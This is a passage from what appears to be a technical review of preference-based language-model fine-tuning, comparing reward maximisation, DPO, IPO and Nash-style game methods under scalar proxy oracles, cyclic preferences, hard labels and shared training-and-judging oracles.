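| y₃ | log 2 = 0.69 | 2/3 | 2/11 | 1/2 |

If any policy is allowed, always answering y₂ is best by both standards. Now suppose the policy must make y₁ exactly twice as likely as y₂. It can then always answer y₃, or answer y₁ two thirds of the time and y₂ one third, or mix these two options.

The mixture of y₁ and y₂ has an expected reward of (1/3) × log 9 = 0.73. Always answering y₃ earns log 2 = 0.69, so reward maximisation chooses the mixture. In a direct comparison, however, y₃ wins with probability

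(2/3) × (2/3) + (1/3) × (2/11) = 50/99

This is slightly more than half, so the reward-optimal policy loses. Every allowed policy is a combination of the two options, so y₃ also beats or ties all of them and is the Nash policy under the constraint.

The expected reward counts all of y₂'s large score, but in a comparison a high score can't do more than win. The mixture gets its high average from y₂, which it gives only a third of the time, and otherwise it gives the worst response. Other scores make the margin much larger than 50/99. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ score 0, 16 and 5, the mixture still has a higher expected reward than y₃, 5.33 against 5, but loses to it 66% of the time.

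Munos and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty could approximately impose the fixed ratio through a two-step decision. The policy first decides whether to answer y₃, and if not, it chooses between y₁ and y₂, with a heavy penalty for departing from a reference policy that favours y₁ two to one. Language models make similar sequential choices, since the first words of an answer limit how it can continue. The example therefore gives a second reason why methods can disagree under a scalar proxy. Even when a single score explains every preference, a high average score and a high chance of winning are different goals.

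### Near-certain preferences weaken the penalty

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues put these goals into one formula. With y drawn from the policy π and y' from the reference policy μ, they maximise

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))] − τ KL(π ‖ μ)

where Ψ is any function that never decreases. Setting Ψ(q) = q gives IPO. Setting Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) turns each probability into log-odds. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, those log-odds are r(y) − r(y'), and since the average of r(y') does not depend on π, the result is the RLHF objective.

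The log-odds grow very quickly near certainty. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to its log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. The first change increases the win rate by 0.9 percentage points and the second by 41. Reward maximisation thus gives a policy a strong incentive to make near-certain wins slightly more certain, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say may be undesirable.

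The penalty stops working if everyone prefers A to B, because the fitted score gap is then infinite. A larger τ can counteract any finite gap, but an infinite gap gives B a probability of zero whatever the value of τ.

Unanimous labels are more common in small samples than true unanimity is among people. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. If an experimenter collects three labels for the pair, all three favour A 51% of the time, and the best-fitting reward gap is then infinite. With one label per pair, every observed preference looks certain because there is no second label to disagree with the first.

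Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that an imperfectly fitted reward model helps ordinary RLHF work as well as it does. Developers regularise the reward model, so its scores stay finite even when fitting the labels exactly would require infinite scores, and the KL penalty still influences the policy. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model. Early stopping can still limit the damage, but the resulting policy then depends on when training stops as well as on τ.

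### What hard labels do to DPO and IPO

A scalar proxy with hard labels makes every preference certain. If human labellers kept labelling the same pair, some would eventually choose the less popular response, and the best-fitting gap would return to a finite value. The proxy always gives a pair the same label, so collecting more labels from it does not make the gap finite.

DPO's target policy depends on how the proxy labels pairs of responses. If the proxy samples its labels with probability σ(r − r'), DPO aims for a policy proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ), where r is the proxy's score. If the proxy gives hard labels, always preferring the higher-scoring response, DPO's loss pushes the implicit reward gap between the two responses towards infinity, however close their scores are. DPO then aims for the top-scoring response at every value of τ, so hard labels in effect remove the KL penalty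 from its target.

IPO keeps its penalty. If A always beats B and the two are equally likely under the reference policy, their average win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, because each response also meets itself half the time. The difference is 1/2, so IPO gives A a probability of σ(0.5/τ):

| τ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 |

More generally, a response's average win rate under hard labels is its percentile among the reference policy's responses, ranked by score. IPO then aims for the reference policy reweighted by exp(percentile/τ), with the percentile written as a fraction. At τ = 0.1, the weight on a response at the 90th percentile is e⁴, or about 55, times the weight on one at the median. This ratio depends only on the share of the reference policy's responses that score between the two, not on how far apart their scores are.

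Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran a small experiment on what amounts to a hard-labelled dataset. It had three responses and one label for each pair, all consistent with the order A, B, C. They trained one policy with DPO and another with IPO for 18,000 steps at each of several values of τ. DPO converged to always answering A at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

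They also found that DPO pushes a response's probability towards zero if the response never wins a comparison. They expect this to be the more common problem in real data, since a small dataset drawn from a huge set of possible responses will include many responses only once. If each response appears in exactly one pair, half of them never win.

Human datasets, like datasets of hard proxy labels, often have only one label per pair, but when people disagree, their labels on similar pairs conflict. A neural network shares what it learns across prompts, so these conflicts limit how far it can separate the responses. Hard labels from one score conflict much less, because the same rule produced all of them. An experiment that uses them is therefore likely to exaggerate both DPO's tendency to ignore the penalty and IPO's resulting advantage.

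### What a cyclic oracle would show

The two targets differ most when there is no Condorcet winner. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with three types of annotator. Type 1 always prefers B to A, type 2 always prefers A to C, and type 3 always prefers C to B. On every other pair, each type chooses at random. If the types are equally common, their pooled preferences form a cycle like the earlier one, with B beating A, A beating C and C beating B, each with probability 2/3.

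Now let the share of type 1 be 1/3 − ε and the share of each other type 1/3 + ε/2. With uniformly sampled pairs, a positive ε raises A's average win rate slightly above C's and lowers B's slightly below C's, so a fitted reward model ranks A first. If ε is negative, the model ranks B first. Without a penalty, the Nash policy gives A and B a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each and C a probability of 1/3 − ε.

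| Share of type 1 | Reward maximisation | Nash policy: A | Nash policy: B | Nash policy: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.3% (ε = 0.01) | Always A | 33.8% | 33.8% | 32.3% |
| 34.3% (ε = −0.01) | Always B | 32.8% | 32.8% | 34.3% |

Changing the mix of survey respondents by two percentage points completely changes the reward-maximising policy but barely affects the Nash policy. Munos and colleagues regard the Nash policy's near-uniform mixture as better aligned with the diversity of people's preferences. The mixture is also guaranteed not to lose to any rival policy more than half the time, whereas always answering A loses to always answering B about two thirds of the time.

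The jump is sharpest without a KL penalty. When ε is small, the fitted scores of A, C and B are approximately ε, 0 and −ε. At ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, reward maximisation gives them probabilities of about 37%, 33% and 30%, also close to uniform. At τ = 0.001, the coefficient in Anthropic's 2022 paper, it makes A about 22,000 times as likely as C. The contrast therefore appears when the penalty is weak, but a moderate penalty can hide it.

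A scalar proxy removes the contrast between the Nash policy and reward maximisation. If an experimenter fits a reward model to these annotators' preferences and uses it as the oracle, A is the Condorcet winner when ε is positive and B is when ε is negative. The unpenalised Nash policy then jumps from one to the other as ε changes sign, just as the reward-maximising policy does. An experiment with this oracle could not show the stability that Munos and colleagues present as an advantage of the Nash policy.

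### Randomising or committing to one answer

Some developers may not want that stability if it requires a policy that chooses its answers at random. Pásztor and colleagues object that such randomness can be undesirable when an application needs consistency and reliability. In a three-way cycle with equal groups, the Nash policy chooses each response with equal probability, which is the most random a policy over three responses can be.

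Their alternative is a game in which the players move in turn. A Leader gives a response y, and a Follower sees it and gives a response y' of its own. The Leader tries to maximise P(y ≻ y'), and the Follower tries to minimise it. Without penalties, the Follower's best move is whichever response has the highest chance of beating y. The Leader can work this out in advance, so it chooses the response whose worst match-up is least bad:

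maximise over y the value of min over y' of P(y ≻ y')

The Leader gains nothing by randomising, because the Follower sees the actual response before it moves. A deterministic solution therefore always exists.

Suppose 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. A wins 40% of the time in its worst match-up, B wins 35% and C wins 25%, so the Leader chooses A. Pásztor and colleagues show that in this kind of cycle, the Leader always picks the favourite of the largest group.

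| Target, without a penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation, uniformly sampled pairs | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash policy | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Leader | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The three targets differ here. Reward maximisation chooses B, which has the highest average win rate. The Nash policy gives C more often than B, although more people rank B first, because its probabilities must be set so that every possible rival wins exactly half the time against it.

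The Leader's consistency also has a drawback, because the Leader switches completely from A to B if the two largest groups change places. The Nash policy avoids this kind of jump. However, the Leader's choice, unlike that of reward maximisation, does not depend on which pairs the experimenter sampled.

Pásztor and colleagues also use the Follower after training. When a user rejects an answer, the Follower supplies another that most people would prefer to the rejected one. With three equal groups and a Leader that starts at random, a user whose favourite is A has a 67% chance of seeing it within two answers, compared with 56% for two independent draws from the Nash policy. Within three answers, the chances are 100% and 70%, because the Follower cycles from A to C to B and back to A.

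KL penalties make the solution unique and give it a closed form. The Follower's policy is its reference policy reweighted by exp(P(y' ≻ y)/τ_F), where τ_F is its own penalty coefficient. Given this policy, each of the Leader's responses has a fixed expected win rate, which the Leader maximises with an ordinary KL penalty. This is still reward maximisation, but the reward is bounded and calculated from pairwise preferences instead of being a Bradley-Terry score.

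Under a single scalar proxy, the sequential game also has no purpose. The Leader's safest choice is the top-scoring response, which no reply beats more than half the time. If the Leader gives any other response, the Follower's best reply under Bradley-Terry probabilities is that same top-scoring response. A second request then returns the same answer, and there is no cycle for the Follower to explore.

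## How the substitution affects comparisons between training methods

An experiment that compares training methods needs an oracle to label the responses that the methods learn from, and a judge to compare the finished policies. Sometimes the same model is used for both. The choice of oracle and the choice of judge can each affect which method wins. If the oracle is a scalar proxy, reward maximisation and the preference game have the same best policy apart from the effect of the KL penalty, so a gap between two methods must come from factors such as the penalty, the optimiser, the tuning or the judge.

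### Gains on labels without cycles

Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO) is the central case. Wu and colleagues argue for MNPO on the grounds that preferences can be non-transitive, but they took the preferences for its main version, TD-MNPO, from a single reward model, ArmoRM. They started from Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, trained it for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini to judge the results. Of the benchmarks below, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure the percentage of wins against fixed reference answers, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. MT-Bench gives an average score out of ten.

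| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| TD-MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

SPPO and INPO are earlier methods in which a policy plays the preference game against itself. INPO, the strongest baseline, comes from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). In each round, the current policy π_t generates two responses, the oracle picks a winner y_w and a loser y_l, and a squared loss pulls the following quantity towards 1/(2η):

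log [π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − (τ/η) log [μ(y_w)/μ(y_l)] − (1 − τ/η) log [π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)]

Here τ is the KL coefficient and 1/η is the learning rate. Minimising the loss makes the new policy favour the winner more strongly than a blend of the reference policy and the current policy does. TD-MNPO blends several past policies, each with its own weight, and treats them as the opposing players.

In both losses, the oracle only decides which response is y_w. Adding players changes the mix of players but not the preferences. ArmoRM's preferences contain no cycles, so TD-MNPO can't have outperformed its rivals by handling cycles better. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gains come from accommodating diverse and non-transitive preferences, but this experiment can't show that.

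Wu and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that the extra policies make training more stable. TD-MNPO scored 53.32, 54.34, 57.27 and 57.42 on AlpacaEval 2 with one, two, three and four players, so most of the gain came with the third player. They classify INPO as a three-player method that differs from TD-MNPO in which past policies it uses and how it weights them. They searched over those weights and over η for TD-MNPO but reproduced INPO with the settings in its paper, so some of TD-MNPO's 1.18-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 may come from tuning.

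It is also unclear whether the baselines learned from ArmoRM, because the description of the experiments names it as the oracle only for TD-MNPO. Wu and colleagues followed SPPO's official code and INPO's published settings. The INPO paper used two oracles, neither of them ArmoRM, and Zhang and colleagues note that SPPO needs scores from a pairwise preference model. If the baselines kept their original oracles, the table compares oracles as well as methods. If every method used ArmoRM, the comparison is fairer, but none of the methods learned from cyclic preferences.

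The ranking doesn't depend on one judge. Wu and colleagues averaged three runs under each of three LLM judges, and their method led INPO by 4.8 points under GPT-4, 1.4 under GPT-4.1 and 1.0 under GPT-5-mini. Results varied little between runs under the two newer judges, but that doesn't account for variation from the choice of benchmark prompts. With 805 instructions, a single win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the error on a difference between two policies is smaller when both answer the same prompts.

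On Arena-Hard, the SPPO-trained model scored lower than its starting model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which used a different starting model, SPPO raised the score from 10.2 to 29.2. Part of TD-MNPO's lead on this benchmark may therefore be due to the SPPO baseline working badly in this set-up.

### Three reward models in one game

The second version of the method, HT-MNPO, gives each of three players its own reward model and produces three finished policies. Wu and colleagues also ran it with two players, and averaged those results over the possible partners:

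| Player's reward model | AlpacaEval 2, two players | AlpacaEval 2, three players | Arena-Hard, three players | MT-Bench, three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 55.43 | 57.63 | 50.93 | 7.52 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 54.25 | 56.01 | 50.34 | 7.40 |
| Athene-RM | 55.71 | 59.64 | 51.17 | 7.07 |

Only the ArmoRM player has a direct counterpart, because TD-MNPO used the same reward model. It scored 0.36 points higher than TD-MNPO on AlpacaEval and 0.49 higher on MT-Bench, but 1.33 lower on Arena-Hard. The Athene player has the highest AlpacaEval score of all the policies trained from Gemma-2-9B. But no run used Athene as the only oracle, so the other players could have helped, or Athene's preferences could just be close to GPT-5-mini's.

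Adding the third player raised the AlpacaEval scores by 1.8 to 3.9 points, but this is weak evidence that diverse standards help. In TD-MNPO, going from two players to three raised the score by 2.9 points with ArmoRM alone, so a third policy in the blend seems to add about that much whether or not it brings a new standard.

This version never combines the players' reward models by majority vote, so no policy in it learns from cyclic preferences either. A more direct test would use the majority preference of the three models as the oracle and compare a reward-maximising method with a game-based one.

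### Swapping the oracle and keeping the method

Zhang and colleagues did an experiment that better separates the effect of the oracle from that of the method. They ran iterative DPO and INPO twice each, once with labels from a Bradley-Terry reward model and once with labels from a pairwise preference model. All four policies started from the same LLaMA-3-8B-based model and were trained for three rounds. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on the first two benchmarks, and GPT-4 scored those on the third.

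| Method | Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

INPO keeps most of its lead over DPO when a reward model supplies the labels instead of a preference model. The lead falls from 14.1 points to 9.3 on AlpacaEval but rises from 8.2 to 10.5 on Arena-Hard. This suggests that INPO's advantage does not come mainly from preferences that no score can represent.

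Most of the advantage must therefore come from something the two conditions share, possibly the labelling rule. Both oracles gave hard labels to the best and worst of eight responses. Hard labels push DPO towards a target where the KL penalty has no effect, while a squared loss like INPO's keeps the target finite.

The preference model improved every score in the table, by 0.2 to 5.4 points on the two win-rate benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence for dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption. But a pairwise model can also give better labels because it is more accurate, and their procedure makes this the more likely explanation.

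Zhang and colleagues used the preference model to find the best and worst of eight responses. They ran one knockout tournament among the winners of the initial comparisons and another among the losers, then compared the overall winner with the overall loser. If the overall loser won, they discarded the pair because, ties aside, no ranking could fit the results: a chain of earlier victories already placed the overall winner above the overall loser. Each remaining prompt contributed one pair, and every round used new prompts, so the training data never contained a complete cycle for any prompt.

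*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares a reward model and a preference model that were trained from the same base model on the same data. Both were tested on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers. On reasoning questions, the preference model was more accurate by 6.5 points with a 2-billion-parameter base model and by 7.0 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. In the other three categories, the two were within two points of each other. The preference model might have scored higher with data and settings tuned for it, since Ye and colleagues had mainly tuned them for the reward model.

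Real cycles are unlikely on reasoning questions, here mathematics and coding, because one answer is usually right. A model that reads two solutions side by side may simply find the error more easily. Ye and colleagues did not train policies on the reward model's labels, so their swap shows a difference in oracle quality but not how much that difference affects the policy.

Swapping the oracle also shows which findings do not depend on it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the KL penalty from INPO, the AlpacaEval score fell by 2.2 points with the reward model and by 1.0 with the preference model. The Arena-Hard score fell by 1.1 and 1.3 points, respectively. A researcher who had used only the scalar proxy would still have concluded that the penalty improves scores.

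### When the training oracle is also the judge

The summarisation tournament in which Munos and colleagues introduced their game is an early example of how much the judge matters. They trained an RLHF baseline against a reward model and several game-playing policies against a preference model. Both models were trained on the same human comparisons. Each game-playing policy faced an opponent that mixed the current policy with the reference policy. The parameter β sets the reference policy's share, from 0 (the policy plays itself) to 1 (it plays only the reference policy).

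Munos and colleagues evaluated the policies with two models. One was the preference model used to train the game-playing policies, with an adjustment for the KL penalty. The other was PaLM 2, a much larger model that was not used in the training.

| Share of the reference policy in the opponent, β | Win rate over RLHF, training preference with KL adjustment | Win rate over RLHF, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
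| 0 (self-play) | 0.741 | 0.489 |
| 0.125 | 0.769 | 0.598 |
| 0.25 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| 0.375 | 0.744 | 0.561 |
| 0.5 | 0.661 | 0.501 |
| 0.625 | 0.450 | 0.436 |
| 0.75 | 0.340 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.148 |

Self-play beat RLHF about three quarters of the time under the first judge but lost narrowly under the second, PaLM 2. The 95% margin of error for PaLM 2 is at most 2.3 points, so only the policies with β = 0.125 and β = 0.375 clearly beat RLHF under that judge. The same game-playing policy was best under both judges, but its lead was much smaller under PaLM 2.

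The 25-point drop for self-play reflects a change of formula as well as a change of judge, so it does not measure the home advantage alone. Only the first set of figures includes a penalty for each policy's distance from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues also tuned the penalties separately, settling on τ = 0.008 for the game and τ = 0.05 for RLHF. These values are closer than they look, because for small score gaps 0.008 in the game corresponds to about 0.032 for RLHF.

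A more recent example of the same problem comes from Ye and colleagues, who used a preference model built on LLaMA-3-8B both to label the training data for DPO and IPO and to judge the finished policies. IPO beat DPO 59% of the time under this judge, but the two scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 was the judge (9.36 for IPO and 9.33 for DPO).

The two evaluations used different prompts, so the judge may not explain all of the discrepancy. But Ye and colleagues also chose IPO's penalty from three values by using the same preference model to compare the resulting policies, while they took DPO's penalty from earlier work. This gave IPO an advantage under that model that it might not keep under another judge. Their online version of IPO, which collects new labels over three rounds, showed a convincingly large gain under either judge, beating ordinary IPO 78% of the time under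 the preference model and scoring 17.67 on AlpacaEval.

If a researcher tries many settings and keeps the one that scores best under the oracle, the final policy fits that oracle's quirks a little better than a typical run would. This effect is easy to overlook because no training step uses the test results. Pásztor and colleagues chose the settings for all their methods by win rate under the training oracle, searching 9 combinations for the reward-maximising method, 27 for their own Leader–Follower method and 45 for the Nash method.

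The HelpSteer2 tournament also shows how badly a shared oracle can mislead. The same vote among five attribute reward models was used to train and judge the policies, which all started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The reward-maximising policy, trained with the RLOO algorithm, beat the starting model 59% of the time, compared with 72% for the Nash policy, 73% for the Leader and 80% for the Follower. The Leader and the Nash policy almost exactly tied head to head.

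When Pásztor and colleagues drew several responses per prompt, they found that RLOO had collapsed to a stock refusal to talk about politics. Two of the five reward models favour low complexity and low verbosity, both of which a short refusal has. RLOO beat the starting model 89% and 85% of the time on those attributes, but only 39% of the time on correctness and 32% on helpfulness. Its win rate in the tournament was therefore 59%, even though few users would want such a policy. A judge that read the answers independently would probably have noticed the collapse.

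RLOO also optimised a different target from the one the tournament measured. It maximised the average of the five rewards, so a large gain on one attribute could make up for losses on others, while the judge counted votes. The Nash policy and the Leader trained directly on the vote. The Follower had a further advantage because it saw the Leader's answer and improved on it, while the other policies had one attempt.

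This vote produced cycles on 57% of the prompts, whereas ArmoRM's preferences produced none. The experiment could have shown whether game-based methods handle cycles better, but RLOO's collapse and its different target are enough to explain the gap. One way to isolate the effect of cycles would be to report the results separately for prompts with and without them. Another would be to train RLOO on each response's win rate under the vote, so that all the methods learn from the same preferences.

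In a larger experiment, Pásztor and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter critic to supply pairwise labels and GPT-4 as a separate judge on AlpacaEval 2. With length correction, the Leader scored 35.0 and a DPO-trained version of the same starting model scored 33.4. Without it, DPO led by 40.2 to 25.6. Using an independent judge solves only part of the problem, because the DPO version had learned from other models' answers and different labels, so the result compares whole training pipelines rather than training methods alone.

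### A benchmark with one opponent

Even with an independent judge, an evaluation may not test what a game-based method is designed to achieve. A Nash policy is meant to win at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard compare every policy with the same reference answers, and a win rate against one opponent is not enough to establish this.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, and the reference answer is always B. A policy that always answers A wins 67% of its comparisons. The Nash policy, which gives each response a third of the time, wins 50%, as it would against any opponent. When preferences are strongly cyclic, a benchmark with fixed reference answers would therefore rank a policy that happens to exploit those answers above the Nash policy.

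The summarisation tournament gives a mild real example of a ranking that depends on how policies are compared. According to PaLM 2, RLHF had the highest win rate against the reference policy, at 99.0%, compared with 98.2% for the game-playing policy with β = 0.125. But the game-playing policy beat RLHF in 59.8% of direct comparisons. The reference policy was so weak that almost any trained policy beat it, so win rates against it were of little use for predicting which of two good policies people would prefer.

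Testing a policy in a tournament is more informative than testing it against a single opponent, but a tournament covers only the policies entered. The theory has a stricter measure, the duality gap. In the symmetric two-player game, this is twice the amount by which the strongest possible rival would beat the policy, after allowing for the KL penalties, and it is zero only for the Nash policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap shrinks under an idealised version of their algorithm, but they evaluate their trained language models by benchmark scores. A researcher could estimate the gap for a language model by freezing the finished policy and training a new opponent to beat it. If the opponent's win rate stays near 50%, the policy is hard to exploit, at least by that training method.

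### When the simulator obeys a method's assumptions

A method gains an advantage when its assumptions match the process that generates the labels. This advantage is easy to calculate in the simple case where n responses are about equally good and each pair receives m independent labels. Estimating one pair's log-odds from only that pair's labels gives a variance of about 4/m.

A Bradley-Terry fit also uses indirect evidence, so comparisons of A with B and of B with C help estimate the preference between A and C. Each indirect route through a third response has a variance of 8/m, and there are n − 2 such routes. Combining them with the direct labels gives a variance of 8/(nm). With ten responses this is 0.8/m, so the reward model reaches the same precision as a table of separate probabilities with a fifth as many labels.

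Indirect evidence reduces the number of labels needed if the labels come from σ(r − r'). If they come from the 2/3 cycle, that evidence supports the wrong preference. The fit then converges to 1/2 for every pair, leaving an error of 17 percentage points that more labels cannot remove. Experiments with simulated Bradley-Terry annotators will therefore find that reward models and DPO use data efficiently, while experiments with cyclic annotators will find that both methods fail. Each result is correct for its simulator, but which one applies to people depends on how their preferences compare with the simulated ones.

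The substitution can also favour methods designed for general preferences, and a simulator can favour one side even if it doesn't follow Bradley-Terry. For example, hard labels suit IPO better than DPO because only IPO's target stays finite, and evaluating by vote favours a policy trained on votes.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies both Bradley-Terry preferences and general preferences. In each round of its algorithm, the current policy supplies one response and the reference policy supplies the other. The learner fits a model to all the labels so far and adopts the policy that would be optimal if that model were correct. Earlier algorithms add a bonus for uncertain responses or use a second policy to explore them, but in simulations under both kinds of preferences, the simpler algorithm performed about as well.

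Because the result was the same in both settings, this design supports a conclusion about exploration, but not about which preference model is safer to assume. The algorithm has a separate version for each setting, one that fits a reward model and one that fits a preference model, and each version's guarantee assumes that the true preferences belong to the family it fits. The versions also measure success differently, the first by lost reward and the second by how much a policy gives up against its strongest rival.

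To measure the effect of a wrong assumption, a researcher has to train both the Bradley-Terry learner and the pairwise learner on both Bradley-Terry and general preferences. Of these experiments, Zhang and colleagues' comparison of four policies comes closest to this design. But its two oracles are trained models of unequal accuracy, and nobody knows how far the preference model's labels depart from a single scale.

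### What a known oracle makes it possible to measure

Simulated oracles have advantages besides lower cost. A researcher who knows the oracle exactly can give every method the same labels, repeat a run with a new random seed, and collect enough comparisons to see a small effect. Distinguishing a win rate of 51.18% from an even split at two standard errors takes about 7,200 comparisons. At the $300 per thousand that Dubois and colleagues paid, human labels for one pair of policies would cost over $2,000, and repeating the comparison with different annotators might give a different result.

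Some quantities, such as regret, can be measured only when the oracle is known. Regret is the total shortfall of a learner's policies compared with the optimal one over T rounds. *Greedy Sampling* shows that regret under general preferences grows in proportion to log T, whereas Ye and colleagues' earlier analysis implied growth with the square root of T. With human annotators, researchers can't compute the optimal policy, so they couldn't check either rate directly.

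A known target also makes failures easier to diagnose. With a scalar proxy and no KL penalty, every method that works should end up giving top-scoring responses. If a game-based method does not, the fault lies in the optimiser or the implementation. With only human labels, a researcher would find it much harder to tell a bad optimiser from a bad objective.

These advantages come from using a known oracle, which can be a pairwise preference model instead of a scalar reward model. Ye and colleagues could not afford human labellers or a commercial model, so they followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues but used a preference model as the gold model. They trained it on about 700,000 comparisons from public datasets. Pásztor and colleagues built their oracle by combining five small reward models through a vote. Both oracles are as repeatable as a single score and can represent preferences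 that a single score cannot.

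## Models that compare two responses directly, and what they cost

An experimenter who wants an oracle without a built-in ranking can use a classifier that reads both responses, an LLM judge, or a model that maps each response to a short vector and calculates the preference from the two vectors. All three can represent cyclic preferences, but they differ in how much compute they need and what errors they add.

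| Oracle | Input to each run | Output | Runs to compare every pair of eight responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Prompt and one response | One number | 8 |
| Pairwise classifier | Prompt and two responses | A probability | 28, or 56 in both orders |
| LLM judge | Instructions, prompt and two responses | A choice or a probability | 28, or 56 in both orders |
| Vector model | Prompt and one response | Several numbers | 8 |

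### Reading both responses together

To build a pairwise classifier, a developer joins the prompt and both responses into one text and trains a language model on human choices to predict which response people preferred. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from INPO's) describes two designs. PairRM puts separators between the three texts and adds a small output layer. Munos and colleagues instead wrote the texts into an instruction to an "expert summary rater" and took the preference from the model's score for one possible next word.

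An LLM judge takes much the same input but is quick to set up, because it needs only a prompt with the criteria and no training on preferences. However, any preferences and errors the model already has carry over into the experiment. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compared its judge, GPT-4o-mini, with one person's labels on 500 pairs of chatbot answers, and the two agreed on 442 (88%). This is well above the 65% that Dubois and colleagues found, but the two studies used different pairs, and one person's labels are a weak standard to check a judge against.

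Swapping the order of the responses can change the answer of both kinds of model. A language model reads from left to right, so it can interpret the second response in light of the first but not the reverse. Shuffling the order during training helps, but Zhang and colleagues say, without giving figures, that the output remains "highly asymmetric". LLM judges have the same problem, as Xu and colleagues showed in tests of GPT-4-Turbo.

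Position bias can produce cycles even when all the responses are identical. If a judge always picks the first response and receives the pairs in the orders A–B, B–C and C–A, its labels rank A over B, B over C and C over A.

The usual way to correct for the order of the responses is to run each pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of runs. If a classifier gives A an 80% chance of winning when A comes first and 60% when A comes second, the average is 70%. The averaged probabilities for A and B always sum to 1, and a judge that always picks the first response ends up giving each response 50%.

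### The cost of comparing every pair

Comparing every pair of eight responses takes 28 runs, while scoring them with a reward model takes 8, and each pairwise run also processes a longer text. If the prompt and the responses are each 500 tokens (word pieces) long, the reward model processes 8,000 tokens to score all eight responses. A pairwise classifier processes 42,000 to compare every pair once, or 84,000 to compare them in both orders, and the gap widens with more responses.

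Some methods don't need to compare every pair of responses. Nash-MD generates two responses at each step, so a classifier that compares them runs once, while a reward model would run twice. The extra computation from comparing pairs matters most for methods such as SPPO, which estimate how often each response beats the others in a batch, and for picking the best of many samples.

Pairwise models may also need more labels, because they have to learn from data what a reward model has built in as assumptions. The increase is probably smaller than the fivefold one estimated earlier for a table of separate probabilities, since a neural classifier generalises between similar pairs.

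### A vector for each response

The General Preference Model (GPM), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, avoids the cost of reading every pair. In its simplest form it gives each response two numbers, a and b. The score of y over y' is

s(y ≻ y') = a b' − b a'

and the probability that y wins is σ(s). Swapping the responses gives a' b − b' a, which is the same score with the opposite sign. This property is called skew-symmetry. Since σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s), the probabilities for the two orders always sum to 1. The model also reads each response by itself, so it cannot have a position bias.

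A reward model is the special case where b is 1 for every response. The score then reduces to a − a', which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a as the reward. When b can vary, a response's advantage depends on the response it is compared with.

GPM scales every vector to length 1, so that with two numbers each response is a point on a circle. If y lies at angle θ and y' at angle θ', the score is sin(θ' − θ), and a response therefore beats any other that lies less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from it. Now place three responses 120 degrees apart:

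| Response | a | b | Beats | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | B | 0.866 | 0.70 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.866 | C | 0.866 | 0.70 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.866 | A | 0.866 | 0.70 |

Going anticlockwise from C leads back to A, so the model contains a cycle. A single score places responses on a line, where continuing in one direction never leads back to the start.

These raw scores can't produce a preference stronger than σ(1), or 73%. In training, Zhang and colleagues divide the score by 0.1, which raises 0.866 to 8.66 and the corresponding preference from 70% to 99.98%. The model also multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the prompt.

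Larger versions give each response four, six or eight numbers, treat each pair of numbers as a separate circle (called a subspace), and add up the scores from each circle. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough numbers this form can reproduce any table of log-odds. For an even number n of responses, n numbers per response are enough. A language model can produce far more than eight responses to a prompt, so in practice a GPM only approximates the table.

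For eight responses, the model needs eight runs and then 28 small sums, which take almost no time.

### A test built from cycles

To test whether GPM can learn cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues built some from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt where A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third. They labeled each pair with its winner but left out the criterion. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples, each using three of the four criteria. They trained a GPM and a scalar reward model on each dataset, both starting from the small language model Gemma-2B.

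| Criteria in the cycle | Scalar model | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
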